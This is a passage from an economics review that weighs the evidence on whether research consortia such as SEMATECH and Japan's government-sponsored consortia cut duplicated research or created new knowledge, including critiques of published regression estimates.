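Members' profits rose, as they would if SEMATECH saved duplicated research, but by more than those savings can explain. If members had only saved 1.4% of sales on research, their profits would have risen by 1.4% of sales, and the estimates are about four times that. Even allowing for the standard errors, the plausible range starts at nearly 3% of sales. Something else must also have raised members' profits, whether new knowledge from SEMATECH or good luck in their markets.

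Irwin and Klenow note that, at about the time SEMATECH began, the dollar fell, the United States and Japan made a trade agreement that weakened foreign competition, and memory chips became less important relative to microprocessors. Year fixed effects remove the influence of these changes only if those changes helped all chip makers equally, and the move towards microprocessors surely helped Intel more than most.

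Such good fortune could also have affected the research results. If members' sales grew faster than they could expand their laboratories, research would have fallen as a share of sales even if no firm cancelled a project. The results for research divided by assets are similar, which makes this less likely to be the full explanation, though assets can also grow in a boom.

By the early 1990s SEMATECH was helping to develop better equipment that its members could buy first. Getting better machines for the same money is like getting a price cut, so members should have invested more in equipment. The estimated effect on investment was positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

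Productivity could have been the most informative test. Members could save money or earn higher profits under either hypothesis, but only the commitment hypothesis predicts faster productivity growth, because it implies that members end up knowing more. As it predicts, members' average productivity growth rose from 9.6% a year before 1988 to 13.1% afterwards, while non-members' slipped from 9.2% to 8.9%. But once the regression accounts for the other factors, the estimates range from −0.4 to 5.8 points, with standard errors of about 4 to 5. Even the largest estimate is compatible with anything from a loss of 3 points a year to a gain of more than 14. Irwin and Klenow call these results uninformative.

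The sharing hypothesis is that SEMATECH let its members spend less on research while knowing as much as they would have without it. The regressions support only the first part. They show that members spent relatively less, but they cannot show that members knew as much.

### What members reported

Members' accounts give some direct evidence of duplication. Several told GAO that one of SEMATECH's most important contributions was giving them a place to discuss manufacturing problems. They often found they had been protecting similar trade secrets and struggling with the same difficulties.

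Suppliers had also been duplicating work. One equipment maker, Silicon Valley Group, was trying to develop 28 subsystems at once for a single machine because chip makers had asked for different modifications. A SEMATECH team ranked the requests, which cut nine months from the development time, and the first ten subsystems became the standard version.

Irwin and Klenow asked all 14 current and former members how SEMATECH had affected their total research spending, including dues. Only five replied. Two said they spent less because their research had become more efficient, and three said SEMATECH had made no difference. None reported spending more, which counts against the commitment hypothesis, although the nine firms that did not reply might have answered differently.

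The three firms that reported no change meant that their contributions came out of a fixed research budget. Similarly, when GAO asked members in 1992 whether they would pay more if the government paid less, Texas Instruments and AT&T both answered that higher dues would have to come at the expense of their own projects. Neither hypothesis in its pure form describes such a firm. It spends the same on research after joining a consortium, but exchanges some of its own projects for a share in the joint ones. If the joint projects are more useful to it, its effective research rises.

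Members also reported gains in their factories. Intel believed that SEMATECH had saved it $200 million to $300 million through more efficient production and better yields (the share of chips on a wafer that work). Intel was investing about $17 million a year in the consortium, so even if the savings are a total for the first five years, they are more than twice the cost. NCR told GAO that it was introducing new technology into production 9 to 12 months sooner.

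These benefits are hard to reconcile with pure sharing. If SEMATECH had only replaced work that members would have done anyway, their factories would have improved no faster than before, and all the savings would have appeared in their research budgets. But Intel estimated its figure itself, and nobody knows how much its yields would have improved without SEMATECH.

Not every member was as satisfied as Intel. When GAO asked about the overall return on their contributions, six members, including IBM and Motorola, said they were at least breaking even. AT&T and Texas Instruments said they had done so for the first time in 1991. Harris and LSI Logic had not received the returns they expected, and both had preferred the original programme to improve manufacturing methods to the later work with suppliers. Three others gave examples of benefits but no overall judgement, and Micron, which was leaving,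 did not reply. One would expect such differences if θ varied between members and fell for some when SEMATECH changed direction.

The timing of the benefits also fits poorly with the sharing hypothesis, under which savings should have begun in 1988. One executive told GAO that SEMATECH had spent its first year defining its programme, its second organising itself and its third developing projects. He expected his company to start using many of the results only in late 1991. Members could have cancelled their own tests as soon as SEMATECH agreed to take them over, but a cautious manufacturer might well have kept its own project going until the joint one had worked.

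### Whether sharing justifies a subsidy

Irwin and Klenow's finding in favour of sharing undercuts the case for a subsidy, which they think sharing alone cannot justify.

By their equation, a hypothetical member with $1 billion in sales saves $14 million a year, but $10 million of that comes from taxpayers. If the 14 members had to fund the same research alone, each would pay $20 million in dues to replace $24 million of its own work. Each would save $4 million, so the consortium would still be worth having without the subsidy, but only slightly. With the higher θ that SEMATECH's actual budget implies, members would have had a far stronger incentive to fund all the research themselves. They did keep SEMATECH going after federal funding ended in 1996.

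The argument is weaker if SEMATECH did both kinds of work, which Irwin and Klenow accept is possible. A relative fall of $300 million could be the net result of a larger saving from shared tests and some new spending on research that firms would otherwise have left to others. The government might have had good reason to subsidise that research. Irwin and Klenow also note that benefits to non-members could justify a subsidy. William Spencer, then SEMATECH's chairman, and Peter Grindley made this argument, pointing out that any American firm could eventually buy the equipment that SEMATECH helped to develop.

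The Defense Department had another reason to fund SEMATECH, which was to give American weapons makers a domestic source of advanced chips. Motorola, for example, told GAO that almost 80% of the equipment in a new factory would be American, although it had originally expected to buy most of it abroad. That change could be worth a subsidy to the Defense Department even if Motorola spent the same amount on research.

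## Does the SEMATECH result hold up?

Irwin and Klenow claimed that SEMATECH membership lowered firms' research spending, and that it did so because members had been duplicating each other's work. Flamm and Wang examined both claims in 2003. They thought that spending probably did fall somewhat, but that the fall provides little evidence about duplication.

### From lower spending to less duplication

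Flamm and Wang first object that a fall in spending does not rule out commitment, since firms that set research budgets jointly can also spend less if little knowledge leaks between them. The objection is fairly weak here because SEMATECH did not set its members' own budgets.

Their more damaging objection is that joint research can both replace some of a member's own research and make its other projects more profitable. Irwin and Klenow assume that useful research at SEMATECH is a perfect substitute for a member's own, so that the member can cancel an equal amount of work and change nothing else. They acknowledge that their argument needs this assumption.

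In the earlier example, two firms each needed $12 million of preliminary research and $10 million for its own design to make a product worth $20 million. Neither would start alone, but once they split the preliminary work, they spent $32 million between them. By Irwin and Klenow's reasoning, an economist would attribute this rise to commitment, although the firms had only shared the cost of the preliminary work.

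The result also depends on how much the products are worth. If each were worth $24 million, both firms would go ahead alone and spend $44 million in total, and sharing would cut that to $32 million. The same joint work can therefore raise or lower spending, depending on whether members' projects were already worth doing alone.

Flamm and Wang see no evidence that consortium research and in-house research were perfect substitutes. Members' own accounts of duplicated work suggest that consortium research replaced some in-house research, but it could also have added new research. A fall in members' spending therefore shows only that the savings from avoiding duplication were larger than any spending on new research.

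Irwin and Klenow also consider only firms that are already in the industry. In the extreme case where all 14 members can use everything SEMATECH does, each consortium dollar replaces $14 of their own research, so the industry spends $13 less for the same knowledge. This raises members' profits, which Flamm and Wang expect to attract new firms that also do research. The industry's total effective research could then grow even though each member's research intensity fell.

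They also reject the claim that a subsidy makes sense only when knowledge leaks, citing an argument that Kenneth Arrow made in 1962. Even an inventor with a perfect patent cannot collect an invention's full value without charging each customer a different price. Suppose 100 factories would each pay up to $100,000 for a new process and another 100 would each pay up to $60,000, making it worth $16 million in total. With a single price, the inventor earns the most, $12 million, by charging everyone $60,000. If the research costs $14 million, no firm will do it, even though it is worth doing and no knowledge leaks to competitors.

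In other theories, firms racing for the same patent may together spend too much on research, and a subsidy would make things worse. Flamm and Wang conclude that the case for a subsidy depends on the details. For SEMATECH, those would include the value of its research to chip buyers, which neither they nor Irwin and Klenow estimate.

### Errors in the published estimates

Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data from Irwin and Klenow, ran the original code in a later version of the same software, and could not reproduce many of the results. They also found that the published article had swapped the columns for research divided by sales with those for research divided by assets. The estimates labelled as sales, which ranged from −1.0 to −1.8 percentage points, were therefore for assets. The correct estimates for sales were −1.04 when every firm-year counts equally and −1.53 when firms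 with more assets get more weight.

When Flamm and Wang re-estimated these two figures, the weighted estimate was again −1.53, with a standard error of 0.52, and the unweighted estimate was −0.01, with a standard error of 0.56. The members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so the weighted estimate implies about $317 million less research a year and the unweighted estimate about $2 million less.

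Flamm and Wang explain the discrepancy as a mistake in converting the unweighted coefficient to a percentage. They may have made the mistake themselves, since they give a coefficient one hundredth the size of the published one but the same standard error. This makes little difference, because even the published estimate of −1.04, with a standard error of 0.56, is not statistically significant. When they later kept only firms that made or designed integrated circuits, their unweighted estimates ranged from −0.68 to 0.07, with standard errors of 0.7 to 0.9.

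Only the weighted result therefore holds up. Weighting by assets is reasonable if the aim is to learn what happened to most of the industry's research spending, but it makes the evidence depend heavily on a few large companies, such as Intel and Texas Instruments.

The sample had problems too. Of its 71 firms, 12 did not make semiconductors. Two of these supplied materials, five made other electronic components and five sold something else. Another 11 firms made only simple devices such as single transistors. All six SEMATECH members were among the 11 firms with a broad range of chips, so only five non-members closely resembled them.

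Within that broad group, the weighted estimate is about −1.3, with a standard error of 1.1. Adding the 27 makers of more specialised chips gives −1.52 (standard error 0.55), and adding the 10 firms that design chips without manufacturing them gives −1.21 (standard error 0.52). Removing the irrelevant firms therefore changes the finding little, but a comparison with only the most similar non-members is too imprecise to confirm it.

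### Bias from last year's spending

Irwin and Klenow's regression includes both a fixed effect for each firm and the firm's research intensity in the previous year. This combination biases the results when the data cover few years.

Suppose a firm normally spends 10% of its sales on research, and a one-off purchase raises this to 14% in the second of four years. Spending then returns to 10% for the last two years, so the high year had no effect on later ones. But a fixed effect compares each year with the firm's own average, which the purchase raised to 11%. The high year is therefore 3 points above average and the next year 1 point below, which makes it look as though high spending in one year reduces spending in the next.

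A regression on this firm alone would show each extra point of research intensity lowering the next year's intensity by a third of a point, when the true effect is zero. With 20 years of data, the average would be only 10.2% and the false effect about a twentieth of a point. Adding firms does not shrink the bias the way adding years does. If the estimate of how much one year's spending carries over into the next is wrong, the estimate of how much of a member's spending is due to SEMATECH will also be wrong.

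Irwin and Klenow had more than 20 years of data, but SEMATECH was operating in only six of them. Flamm and Wang tried to remove the bias by analysing year-to-year changes, which eliminates a firm's permanent characteristics without using its average. The previous year's change is still affected by that year's random shocks, so they used research intensity two years earlier and the value of the firm's assets as instruments for it.

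For the broad and specialised chip makers in the original data, the corrected method moves the weighted estimate from −1.52 to 0.05. The new standard error is 1.15, so the plausible range runs from a cut of 2.2 points to a rise of 2.3. The corrected estimate therefore neither supports nor contradicts Irwin and Klenow's finding.

### More firms and more years

Flamm and Wang then added 46 firms and extended the data to 1998, which nearly doubled the number of SEMATECH years covered. The table gives the estimated effect of membership, in percentage points of sales, with standard errors in brackets. The last column uses the method based on yearly changes.

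| Firms included | Equal weights | Weighted by assets | Weighted, yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad chip makers | 1.24 (0.74) | −2.28 (0.92) | −1.13 (1.58) |
| Broad and specialised | −3.96 (5.04) | −2.25 (0.69) | −0.71 (1.23) |
| Broad, specialised and design-only | −6.53 (8.47) | −3.70 (1.37) | −1.02 (2.60) |

Most of the standard errors grew even though the sample was larger. In the equally weighted regression with all three groups, the typical unexplained variation in research intensity rose from about 3 percentage points in the original sample to 41 in the larger one. Young firms probably caused the increase, since a company with almost no sales can spend several times its sales on research.

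Some of the estimates are also hard to believe. In the weighted regression for broad chip makers, 74% of any change in research intensity carries over into the next year. An immediate cut of 2.28% of sales therefore grows over time to 2.28/(1 − 0.74), or nearly 9%. The members in the original sample spent about 11% of sales on research after 1988, so the estimate implies they would have spent about 20% without SEMATECH.

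Flamm and Wang suspected that the problem came from treating SEMATECH's effect as constant, so they let it vary between periods. For broad and specialised makers, weighted by assets, members' research intensity was about 2.3 points lower from 1989 to 1992, 1.6 points lower from 1993 to 1997, and 5.5 points lower in 1998. They speculate that SEMATECH had sped up technological progress so much that by 1998 other companies had to invest heavily to catch up, while members did not need to. But research spending rose sharply as a share of sales across the industry that year, and a fall in non-members' sales could have produced the same gap.

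They also looked at equipment and materials suppliers, which by then were receiving much of SEMATECH's money. Suppliers that joined its partner organisation, SEMI/SEMATECH, had research intensities 0.4 to 1.1 points higher than otherwise expected, but the standard errors were larger than the estimates. A real difference would be a sign of new research outside the chip makers' own accounts.

Flamm and Wang concluded that their model did not fit the data well. They accept that SEMATECH somewhat reduced its members' spending only "to the extent that these exercises can be believed." A modest fall still seems more likely than none, since every weighted estimate from the longer data is negative. The size of the fall is much less certain, so Irwin and Klenow's figure of $300 million a year and the estimates of SEMATECH's usefulness derived from it deserve little confidence.

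### Project returns and share prices

Two other early studies measured outcomes other than members' research spending. In one of them, *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration* (1996), Link, Teece and Finan calculated the rate of return that members earned on a sample of SEMATECH projects completed by April 1993. They did not try to measure the return to society.

This approach can show whether particular projects paid off for members, but not why, because cancelling a duplicate test and learning a new technique both count as benefits. The result also depends heavily on which projects are chosen. SEMATECH invested $75 million in GCA, an American maker of the machines that print circuits on chips, and GCA closed anyway. A few successful projects could have an excellent return even if losses like that one made the whole programme a poor investment. Link and Finan (1997) note in *Quantifying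 the private returns to collaborative research* that consortium managers and member companies tended to doubt that such evaluations could be rigorous.

John Horrigan's 1996 doctoral dissertation, which Flamm and Wang summarise, used share prices instead. Such studies compare how a company's shares move around an announcement with how they would normally move. For example, if a member's shares usually follow the market but rise 3% when SEMATECH reports a technical advance and the market rises 1%, the extra 2 percentage points estimate how much investors think the news is worth to that member.

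Horrigan found a strong positive response for members that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM, Hewlett-Packard and AT&T. Members that mainly sold chips, such as Intel, Texas Instruments and Advanced Micro Devices, gained little. Some non-members seemed to gain too. Competition may explain why the chip sellers gained little. If better equipment lowers every chip maker's costs, chip prices fall and much of the benefit goes to companies that build computers.

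All six members in Irwin and Klenow's sample were the kind of firm that Horrigan found gained little, so Irwin and Klenow's regressions may have missed the firms that benefited most. Horrigan's result also makes it harder to credit SEMATECH with the rise of 5 to 7 percentage points in those six members' profit margins. SEMATECH could still have caused the rise, because investors may have priced in the benefits of membership long before any particular announcement. Share prices also reflect investors' expectations, which could have been wrong.

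### Paying without the government

Federal funding for SEMATECH ended in 1996, after the government had contributed about $850 million. Gordon Moore, Intel's co-founder, recalled in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003) that the industry had decided to stop asking for the money, which surprised people in Washington. Members kept paying, and according to Flamm and Wang they paid more than before. Flamm and Wang think the only certain thing about SEMATECH is that many of its members found it worth the money.

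Economists value evidence of this kind because the firms were spending their own money. It also suggests that Irwin and Klenow's estimates understated the consortium's usefulness to the members that stayed. Without federal matching, a dollar of dues bought $1 of research instead of $2, and only 11 members remained. If they were of equal size and each paid 1% of sales, a consortium dollar had to replace at least 1/11 of a dollar, or about 9.1 cents, of each member's own research for that member to break even. Irwin and Klenow's typical estimate implies 8.6 cents, slightly below break-even, so members should have been close to leaving.

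However, the 11 were a selected group, because the least satisfied members had already quit. Moore said one of SEMATECH's disappointments was that essentially no new American companies had joined, even though the number of chip makers had grown rapidly. New chip makers may have thought the benefits of joining were too small, or found that they could get enough of them without paying.

SEMATECH's work had also changed by then. In 1992 it adopted a plan to shorten the time between generations of chip technology. In 1995 its members decided to work with foreign companies on equipment for 300-millimetre wafers. Moore thought this an ideal project for a consortium, because equipment makers could not afford to develop new machines to suit each chip maker's timetable and the whole industry had to move together. By the early 2000s the organisation, renamed International SEMATECH, had eight American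 and five foreign members.

Their willingness to pay for that programme is weak evidence about the research SEMATECH did between 1988 and 1993. It also does not show that the consortium could have begun without public money. Clark McFadden, who chaired the session at which Moore spoke, thought this unlikely, because the government's involvement had created urgency and made companies afraid of being left out. A firm with that fear might pay its dues mainly to avoid falling behind its rivals, even if the consortium did little for its members as a group.

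Moore judged SEMATECH more broadly, pointing out that American companies had regained the market share they lost to Japan and that Intel alone was paying more tax every quarter than the government had ever spent on the consortium. But he acknowledged that many factors had contributed to the recovery. Neither comparison shows what would have happened without SEMATECH.

### A later study of members' technology

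Later studies of SEMATECH have mostly measured other outcomes. Whetsell, Leiblein and Wagner (2019), in *Between Promise and Performance*, measured the smallest circuit features each company could manufacture. This is a better measure than spending for this question, because sharing alone would not have made members' technology advance faster.

They converted feature size into a score from 1 to 104, with higher scores for finer features. The average firm scored 59. With firm and year fixed effects for 1992 to 1999, membership raised the score by 9.9 points (standard error 3.5). The researchers expected members to do better because SEMATECH put them at the centre of the industry's network of alliances. Members did become better connected, but accounting for this lowered the estimate only to 9.7.

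The result favours the view that SEMATECH created new knowledge, but it is limited evidence about the original members. With firm fixed effects, a company that belonged throughout the period contributes nothing directly to the estimate, because its membership never changes. The estimate therefore comes from firms that joined or left, many of them foreign companies that joined in 1996, including TSMC and Hyundai. If such firms were already advancing quickly, the estimated effect of membership would include progress they would have made anyway.

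The technology data also begin only in 1990, three years after SEMATECH was founded, so nobody can use them to compare members before and after it began. The average member was behind other firms in 1990 and then improved faster, which could reflect either the consortium's help or ordinary catching up. Whetsell and his co-authors acknowledge the selection problem and avoid causal claims.

Irwin and Klenow's data end in 1993, which may be too early to detect an effect on technology. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, describes a marked acceleration in chip technology from the mid-1990s and links it to a new American research strategy.

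### The National Semiconductor Technology Center

SEMATECH's reputation stayed much stronger than the statistical evidence for it. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside about $11 billion for semiconductor research and called for a new public-private consortium, the National Semiconductor Technology Center. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, described the centre as the part of the law most like SEMATECH. It recommended that the centre copy SEMATECH's industry leadership, flexible research agenda and use of engineers on loan from members.

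The government chose a new non-profit company, Natcast, to run the centre. By February 2025 it had signed up more than 100 members, according to Natcast's *National Semiconductor Technology Center Surpasses 100-Member Milestone* (2025). This membership is weaker evidence of private value than SEMATECH's, because SEMATECH's members paid half its budget, whereas Natcast relied on the government for virtually all of its funding.

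In August 2025 the Department of Commerce declared that the previous administration had created Natcast illegally and that an agreement to give it up to $7.4 billion was void. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the department, took over the centre. As Zhang reported in *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (2025), Natcast laid off most of its staff and the government cancelled funding for three planned research facilities. NIST instead invited proposals of at least $10 million and urged applicants to offer taxpayers a financial return, as a venture capital fund would expect.

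The money now goes to individual companies. In November 2026, for instance, NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Atom Computing* (2026) reported an award of up to $100 million to one quantum computer maker. The same year, GAO recommended that the Department of Commerce set out how and when it would make the centre comply with the law, and the department agreed.

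## The case that consortia create new knowledge: Japan

SEMATECH was a single consortium, and the main estimates of its effects rest on six of its members. Japanese ministries sponsored hundreds of consortia, and many firms belonged to several at once, so economists can test whether a firm's research is more productive when the firm belongs to more consortia. Branstetter and Sakakibara, who did most of this research, found that members obtained more patents from a given amount of research spending and did not spend less, which suggests that consortia gave them knowledge they would not otherwise have had. However, the gain is small in their stricter tests.

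### How the Japanese system worked

Japan's government began promoting joint research in 1959, when its trade ministry and several aircraft makers set out to build a turboprop airliner. In *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan*, Sakakibara describes how a 1961 law then let firms pool money and researchers in non-profit associations, with tax breaks on their research equipment. Japan was opening its markets and had to phase out subsidies to individual companies, so it subsidized the associations instead. From then on, a firm that wanted a large research subsidy generally had to join a consortium.

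Sakakibara identified 237 government-sponsored consortia from the years 1959 to 1992. They involved 1,171 companies and had about 13 members on average. The ministries usually paid part of the cost and tried, not always successfully, to get all the results to every member. From the early 1980s they also looked for firms with complementary research skills and often brought together firms that did not compete directly. In theory, such partners can teach each other more and risk less by sharing what they know.

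Japanese firms also had few other ways to learn from one another. Large companies employed researchers for life, and hardly any moved to a competitor. Mergers were uncommon, and universities spread less knowledge between companies than American universities did. A consortium could therefore replace some of the informal exchange that occurs in the United States when engineers change jobs or hope to. If this was the main benefit of consortia, they should help firms more in Japan than in the United States.

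### The VLSI project

The consortium that made the system famous worked on very-large-scale integrated circuits (VLSI), the next generation of computer chips. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba ran it from 1976 to 1979 with two of their joint ventures. According to Japan's industry ministry, METI, it cost about 73 billion yen, of which the government paid 29 billion. Sakakibara gives a total of 130 billion yen for 1975 to 1985, 22% of it public. The public share is again about 29 billion yen, so her higher total probably includes more years of private spending.

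The members did part of the work in a joint laboratory, where about 100 researchers from the five companies and a government institute shared a building rented from NEC. Its director, Yasuo Tarui, attributed the laboratory's success partly to its focus on basic problems that all the companies faced. The researchers studied crystals and ways to make finer circuits, but not design techniques that were close to products, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*.

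Japan's share of the world chip market rose from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988, and governments in the United States and Europe set up consortia in response. But this rise is weak evidence of what the Japanese consortium achieved. All of Japan's major chip makers belonged to it, so there are no similar Japanese firms to compare them with, and the members might have caught up with American companies anyway.

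### Firms that joined more consortia

Branstetter and Sakakibara (1998), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, avoided this problem by studying many consortia together. For each firm in each year from 1983 to 1989, they counted the consortia it belonged to. They then estimated how its patents varied with that number:

log(patents) = constant + β₁ × log(research spending) + β₂ × number of consortia + industry and year effects

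The equation holds research spending constant, so β₂ measures the gain in research productivity, which is the extra patents a firm gets from the same spending when it belongs to one more consortium. If β₂ is 0.05, a firm with 100 patents a year would have about 105 if it belonged to one more consortium. The patents are U.S. patents, which Japanese firms seek mainly for their better ideas. A similar equation, with research spending on the left, tests whether firms in more consortia spend more on research.

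Because ministries preferred firms with strong research, Branstetter and Sakakibara estimated the equations in several ways to deal with selection. A random-effects regression compares firms with each other as well as with themselves over time, and assumes that a firm's permanent qualities are unrelated to the number of consortia it joins. A fixed-effects regression drops that assumption and uses only changes within each firm. Their supplementary tables give these coefficients for one more consortium:

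| Outcome | Method | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | Random effects | 0.0139 | 0.006 |
| Research spending | Fixed effects | 0.0008 | 0.007 |
| Patents for given spending | Random effects | 0.029 | 0.010 |
| Patents for given spending | Fixed effects | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Patents for given spending | Instrumental variable | 0.050 | 0.011 |

With random effects, research spending is 1.4% higher for each additional consortium. With fixed effects, the difference is less than 0.1%, with a plausible range from -1.3% to 1.5%. The two standard errors are almost the same, so a loss of precision does not explain why the rise disappears with fixed effects. Firms in many consortia spent more on research, but there is no sign that a given firm spent more when it joined another one. Ministries may have invited the big spenders more often.

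The result for patents is more robust. With fixed effects, membership in one more consortium is associated with 2.3% more patents for the same research spending, though the estimate falls just short of statistical significance.

Branstetter and Sakakibara used a firm's participation in earlier years as an instrumental variable for its current participation. They reasoned that officials tend to choose the same firms again out of habit, whatever the quality of their research at the time. Participation was persistent, with a correlation of 0.91 between one year and three years before. But if officials first chose a firm because it was good at research, and it stayed good, then its earlier participation reflects the same advantage, and the instrument cannot remove it. This regression does not account for firm size either. The estimate of 5% is therefore less convincing than the smaller fixed-effects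 estimate. Sakakibara later summarised the gain as between 4% and 8%, which looks too high given the regressions that account for size.

Higher productivity alone would not show that consortia create knowledge, because members would also get more patents per yen if sharing let them make the same discoveries for less money. The two hypotheses differ on whether members make more discoveries in total. If the Japanese consortia had only ended duplication, and members had kept the savings, their spending would have fallen and their patents would have stayed the same. Instead, the fixed-effects estimates show no change in spending and probably a small rise in patents. Members seem to have learned slightly more, either because the consortia did research that nobody would have done alone or because members spent their savings on other projects.

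Branstetter and Sakakibara also looked for direct evidence that consortium members learned more from other firms. For each firm, they estimated a spillover pool, the research of all other firms with more weight on those working on similar technologies. They compared frequent participants, defined by a cutoff of five project-years, with other firms. In the random-effects estimates, a 1% larger pool was associated with about 0.45% more patents at the other firms and 1.05% more at frequent participants. This fits the idea that consortia help members use each other's knowledge.

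With fixed effects, however, the extra benefit to frequent participants falls from 0.606 to 0.263, with a standard error of 0.340, so it could easily be due to chance. It could also have a cause unrelated to consortia, since firms with strong laboratories are better at using outside research and also receive more invitations to participate.

The same method gives a similar result in the United States, where researchers change employers much more often. *Measuring the Impact of ATP-Funded Research Consortia on Research Productivity* (Sakakibara and Branstetter, 2002) covers 249 American firms, 65 of which had joined consortia funded by the Advanced Technology Program, a Department of Commerce scheme. With fixed effects, joining one more consortium was associated with nearly 8% more patents. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 2% to 13%, so it does not show that American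 consortia worked better than Japanese ones. But it gives no reason to think consortia help only where researchers stay with one employer for life.

### Patents in the fields that consortia targeted

In their 2002 paper, Branstetter and Sakakibara counted only patents in the fields each consortium targeted, because a firm's total patents are an imprecise measure of what one consortium achieved. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office matched the consortia's stated goals to patent classes.

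The data cover nearly 500 firms and about 145 consortia that began between 1980 and 1992. For most consortia, Branstetter and Sakakibara could compare members with broadly similar firms that had stayed out. They estimated the changes over time that were common to all these firms separately from the additional change among members. This separation matters because ministries may have formed consortia in fields that were about to grow anyway.

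They also accounted for a firm's earlier patents in the field and its estimated share of the consortium's budget. Without the budget, an increase in patents might reflect only the extra money. The table converts some of their coefficients into an index, in which 100 is the expected number of patents before the consortium began:

| Years since the consortium began | Non-members | Members | Members' lead |
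|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 180 | 63% |
| 3 | 157 | 228 | 45% |
| 5 | 155 | 270 | 74% |
| 6 | 212 | 292 | 38% |
| 8 | 235 | 268 | 14% |
| 9 | 165 | 308 | 86% |
| 12 | 188 | 531 | 183% |

Members are far ahead at first. Their lead shrinks from year 6, is no longer statistically significant in year 8, and then grows again. Half of the consortia ended between four and eight years after they began, about when the lead was smallest. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that firms were delaying patents that would otherwise have belonged to the consortium. They also suggest a more innocent explanation, that members used what they had learned to do further research in their own laboratories after the project.

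Both explanations are plausible, but the index for non-members complicates them. Between years 5 and 8, members' patenting barely changed while non-members' rose by half. Members may have held back patents while their field grew, or non-members may have caught up by using knowledge that leaked from the consortium. Between years 8 and 9, the non-members' index fell by 30%, which members' delays in patenting cannot explain.

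Part of the reason is probably that the later years include only the older consortia. The patent data end in 1994, so only consortia that began by 1985 have a ninth year, and only those that began by 1982 have a twelfth. The rise at the end may be specific to a few early projects.

Members' 63% lead in year 0, the year the consortium began, is also suspicious because the joint research had barely started. Ministries may have recruited firms that were already expanding in the field, or members may have hurried to patent existing ideas before sharing them with other companies.

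Branstetter and Sakakibara then ran a stricter test that comes closer to difference-in-differences. They gave each firm a separate fixed effect for each consortium, which removes any permanent advantage the firm had in the consortium's field. They could no longer estimate a separate effect for every year, so they fitted smooth curves to members and non-members. Members still gained significantly relative to non-members, and the gain lasted, but it was only about 5% measured in U.S. patents.

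The 5% is a far better guide than the leads in the table, but it may still be too high. Companies told Branstetter and Sakakibara in interviews that when a consortium's technology looked commercially promising, they often ran a parallel research programme of their own. No data exist on how firms divided their research spending between technologies, so the regressions could not account for these programmes. Some of the extra patents may have come from this spending rather than from more productive research.

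This estimate also casts doubt on the larger ones from 1998. Suppose a firm has 1,000 patents a year, of which 100 are in the field that a consortium targets. A gain of 5% in that field is 5 patents, whereas a gain of even 2.3% in the firm's total is 23. Both can be right only if most of the benefit fell outside the targeted field. That is possible for very general research, but the estimates for total patents more likely still include some of the difference between firms that join many consortia and firms that join few.

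### Robot technology

Lechevalier, Ikeda and Nishimura (2008), in *The Effect of Participation in Government Consortia on the R&D Productivity*, applied a similar method to 12 later government consortia in robotics. They used 13,711 patents that 316 Japanese firms had applied for between 1991 and 2004. Only 94 of these patents came directly from the consortia.

They counted claims, the statements in a patent that define what it protects, rather than patents. A patent with more claims usually covers a broader invention. They lacked figures for firms' spending on robotics, so they used the number of inventors named on the patents to represent research effort. With fixed effects, a firm that had joined more consortia had significantly more claims for the same number of inventors.

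The size of the effect is not entirely clear. Lechevalier and colleagues report that an additional consortium raised a firm's claims by 2.3%, or by 13% among firms that had taken part in one. But in this type of regression, their coefficient of 0.1547 implies a rise of about 17% per consortium. They get 2.3% by multiplying that rise by 0.14, which is probably the average number of past consortia per firm. If so, the 2.3% is an average over all firms, including the many that never joined a consortium.

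The benefit appeared only towards the end of the 1990s, with the sharpest break in 2000. Lechevalier and colleagues attribute this to a change in the ministry's approach. Its earlier projects had narrow goals, such as a robot to deliver meals to elderly and disabled people. In 1998 it began a humanoid robot project as part of a strategy for the whole industry, and later projects divided the work more clearly and involved companies that would use the robots. Better design could explain the improvement, but so could any other change in robotics around that time. The humanoid project met some of its technical goals but led to no commercial products.

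Selection is a problem here as well, because participating firms averaged 152 robotics patents each and the others 29. Lechevalier and colleagues used participation three to five years earlier as an instrument for current participation and still found a benefit. The benefit was no longer significant when they used participation six to eight years earlier, though that may predict current participation too poorly to be a useful instrument.

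Their most original contribution is to compare government projects with private collaboration. The government need not organise joint research that firms would do anyway, even if it helps them. They identified private collaborations from patents whose inventors worked for different organisations, and measured participation in government projects by the number of patents a firm obtained from them. Firms with more patents from government projects, whether in the same year or earlier, had more claims. Private collaboration made a difference only in the same year.

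Interviews with companies suggest a reason. Most said that firms collaborated less than they should, partly because negotiating who would own the results was so troublesome. Government projects settled ownership in advance and had committees to monitor the work. They also involved many firms, while most private collaborations had only two partners.

The evidence that government consortia have an advantage over private collaboration is only suggestive. The claims in a patent from a project count towards the firm's total for that year, so part of the same-year result is automatic. Patents from earlier years do not have this problem, but their effect disappears when the sample includes only firms that took part in government projects. Counting patents also leaves out projects and private collaborations that produced none.

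### What managers thought

Sakakibara (1997), in *Evaluating government-sponsored R&D consortia in Japan*, surveyed senior research managers at companies that had taken part in consortia and received 398 replies. The managers considered the typical project a modest success. They named mostly intangible benefits, such as training for researchers and greater awareness of research, rather than new products. They did not think consortia had been critical to their companies' competitive position.

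Managers may underrate outside ideas and overrate their own laboratories' work, but their verdict still fits better with a gain of 5% in one field than with the leads of 50% or more in the less strict regressions. Patent counts also miss some of the benefits the managers named. If a researcher learns a technique in a consortium and uses it years later on something else, the company has gained knowledge that won't show up in its patents in the targeted field.

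Sakakibara also found no clear link between consortia and the competitiveness of Japanese industries. This is evidence against the belief that consortia were a main cause of Japan's industrial success. It is weaker evidence on whether they helped with research, because a few per cent more patents in one field would hardly affect an industry's position in world markets. Ministries may also have sponsored consortia in struggling industries, which would hide any benefit.

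### Why spending could rise in Japan and fall at SEMATECH

The evidence is weak on both sides of the contrast economists often draw between Japanese consortia, whose members spent more on research, and SEMATECH, whose members spent less. The Japanese increase disappears once the regression includes firm fixed effects, and Flamm and Wang's corrected estimate for SEMATECH is close to zero with a wide margin of error.

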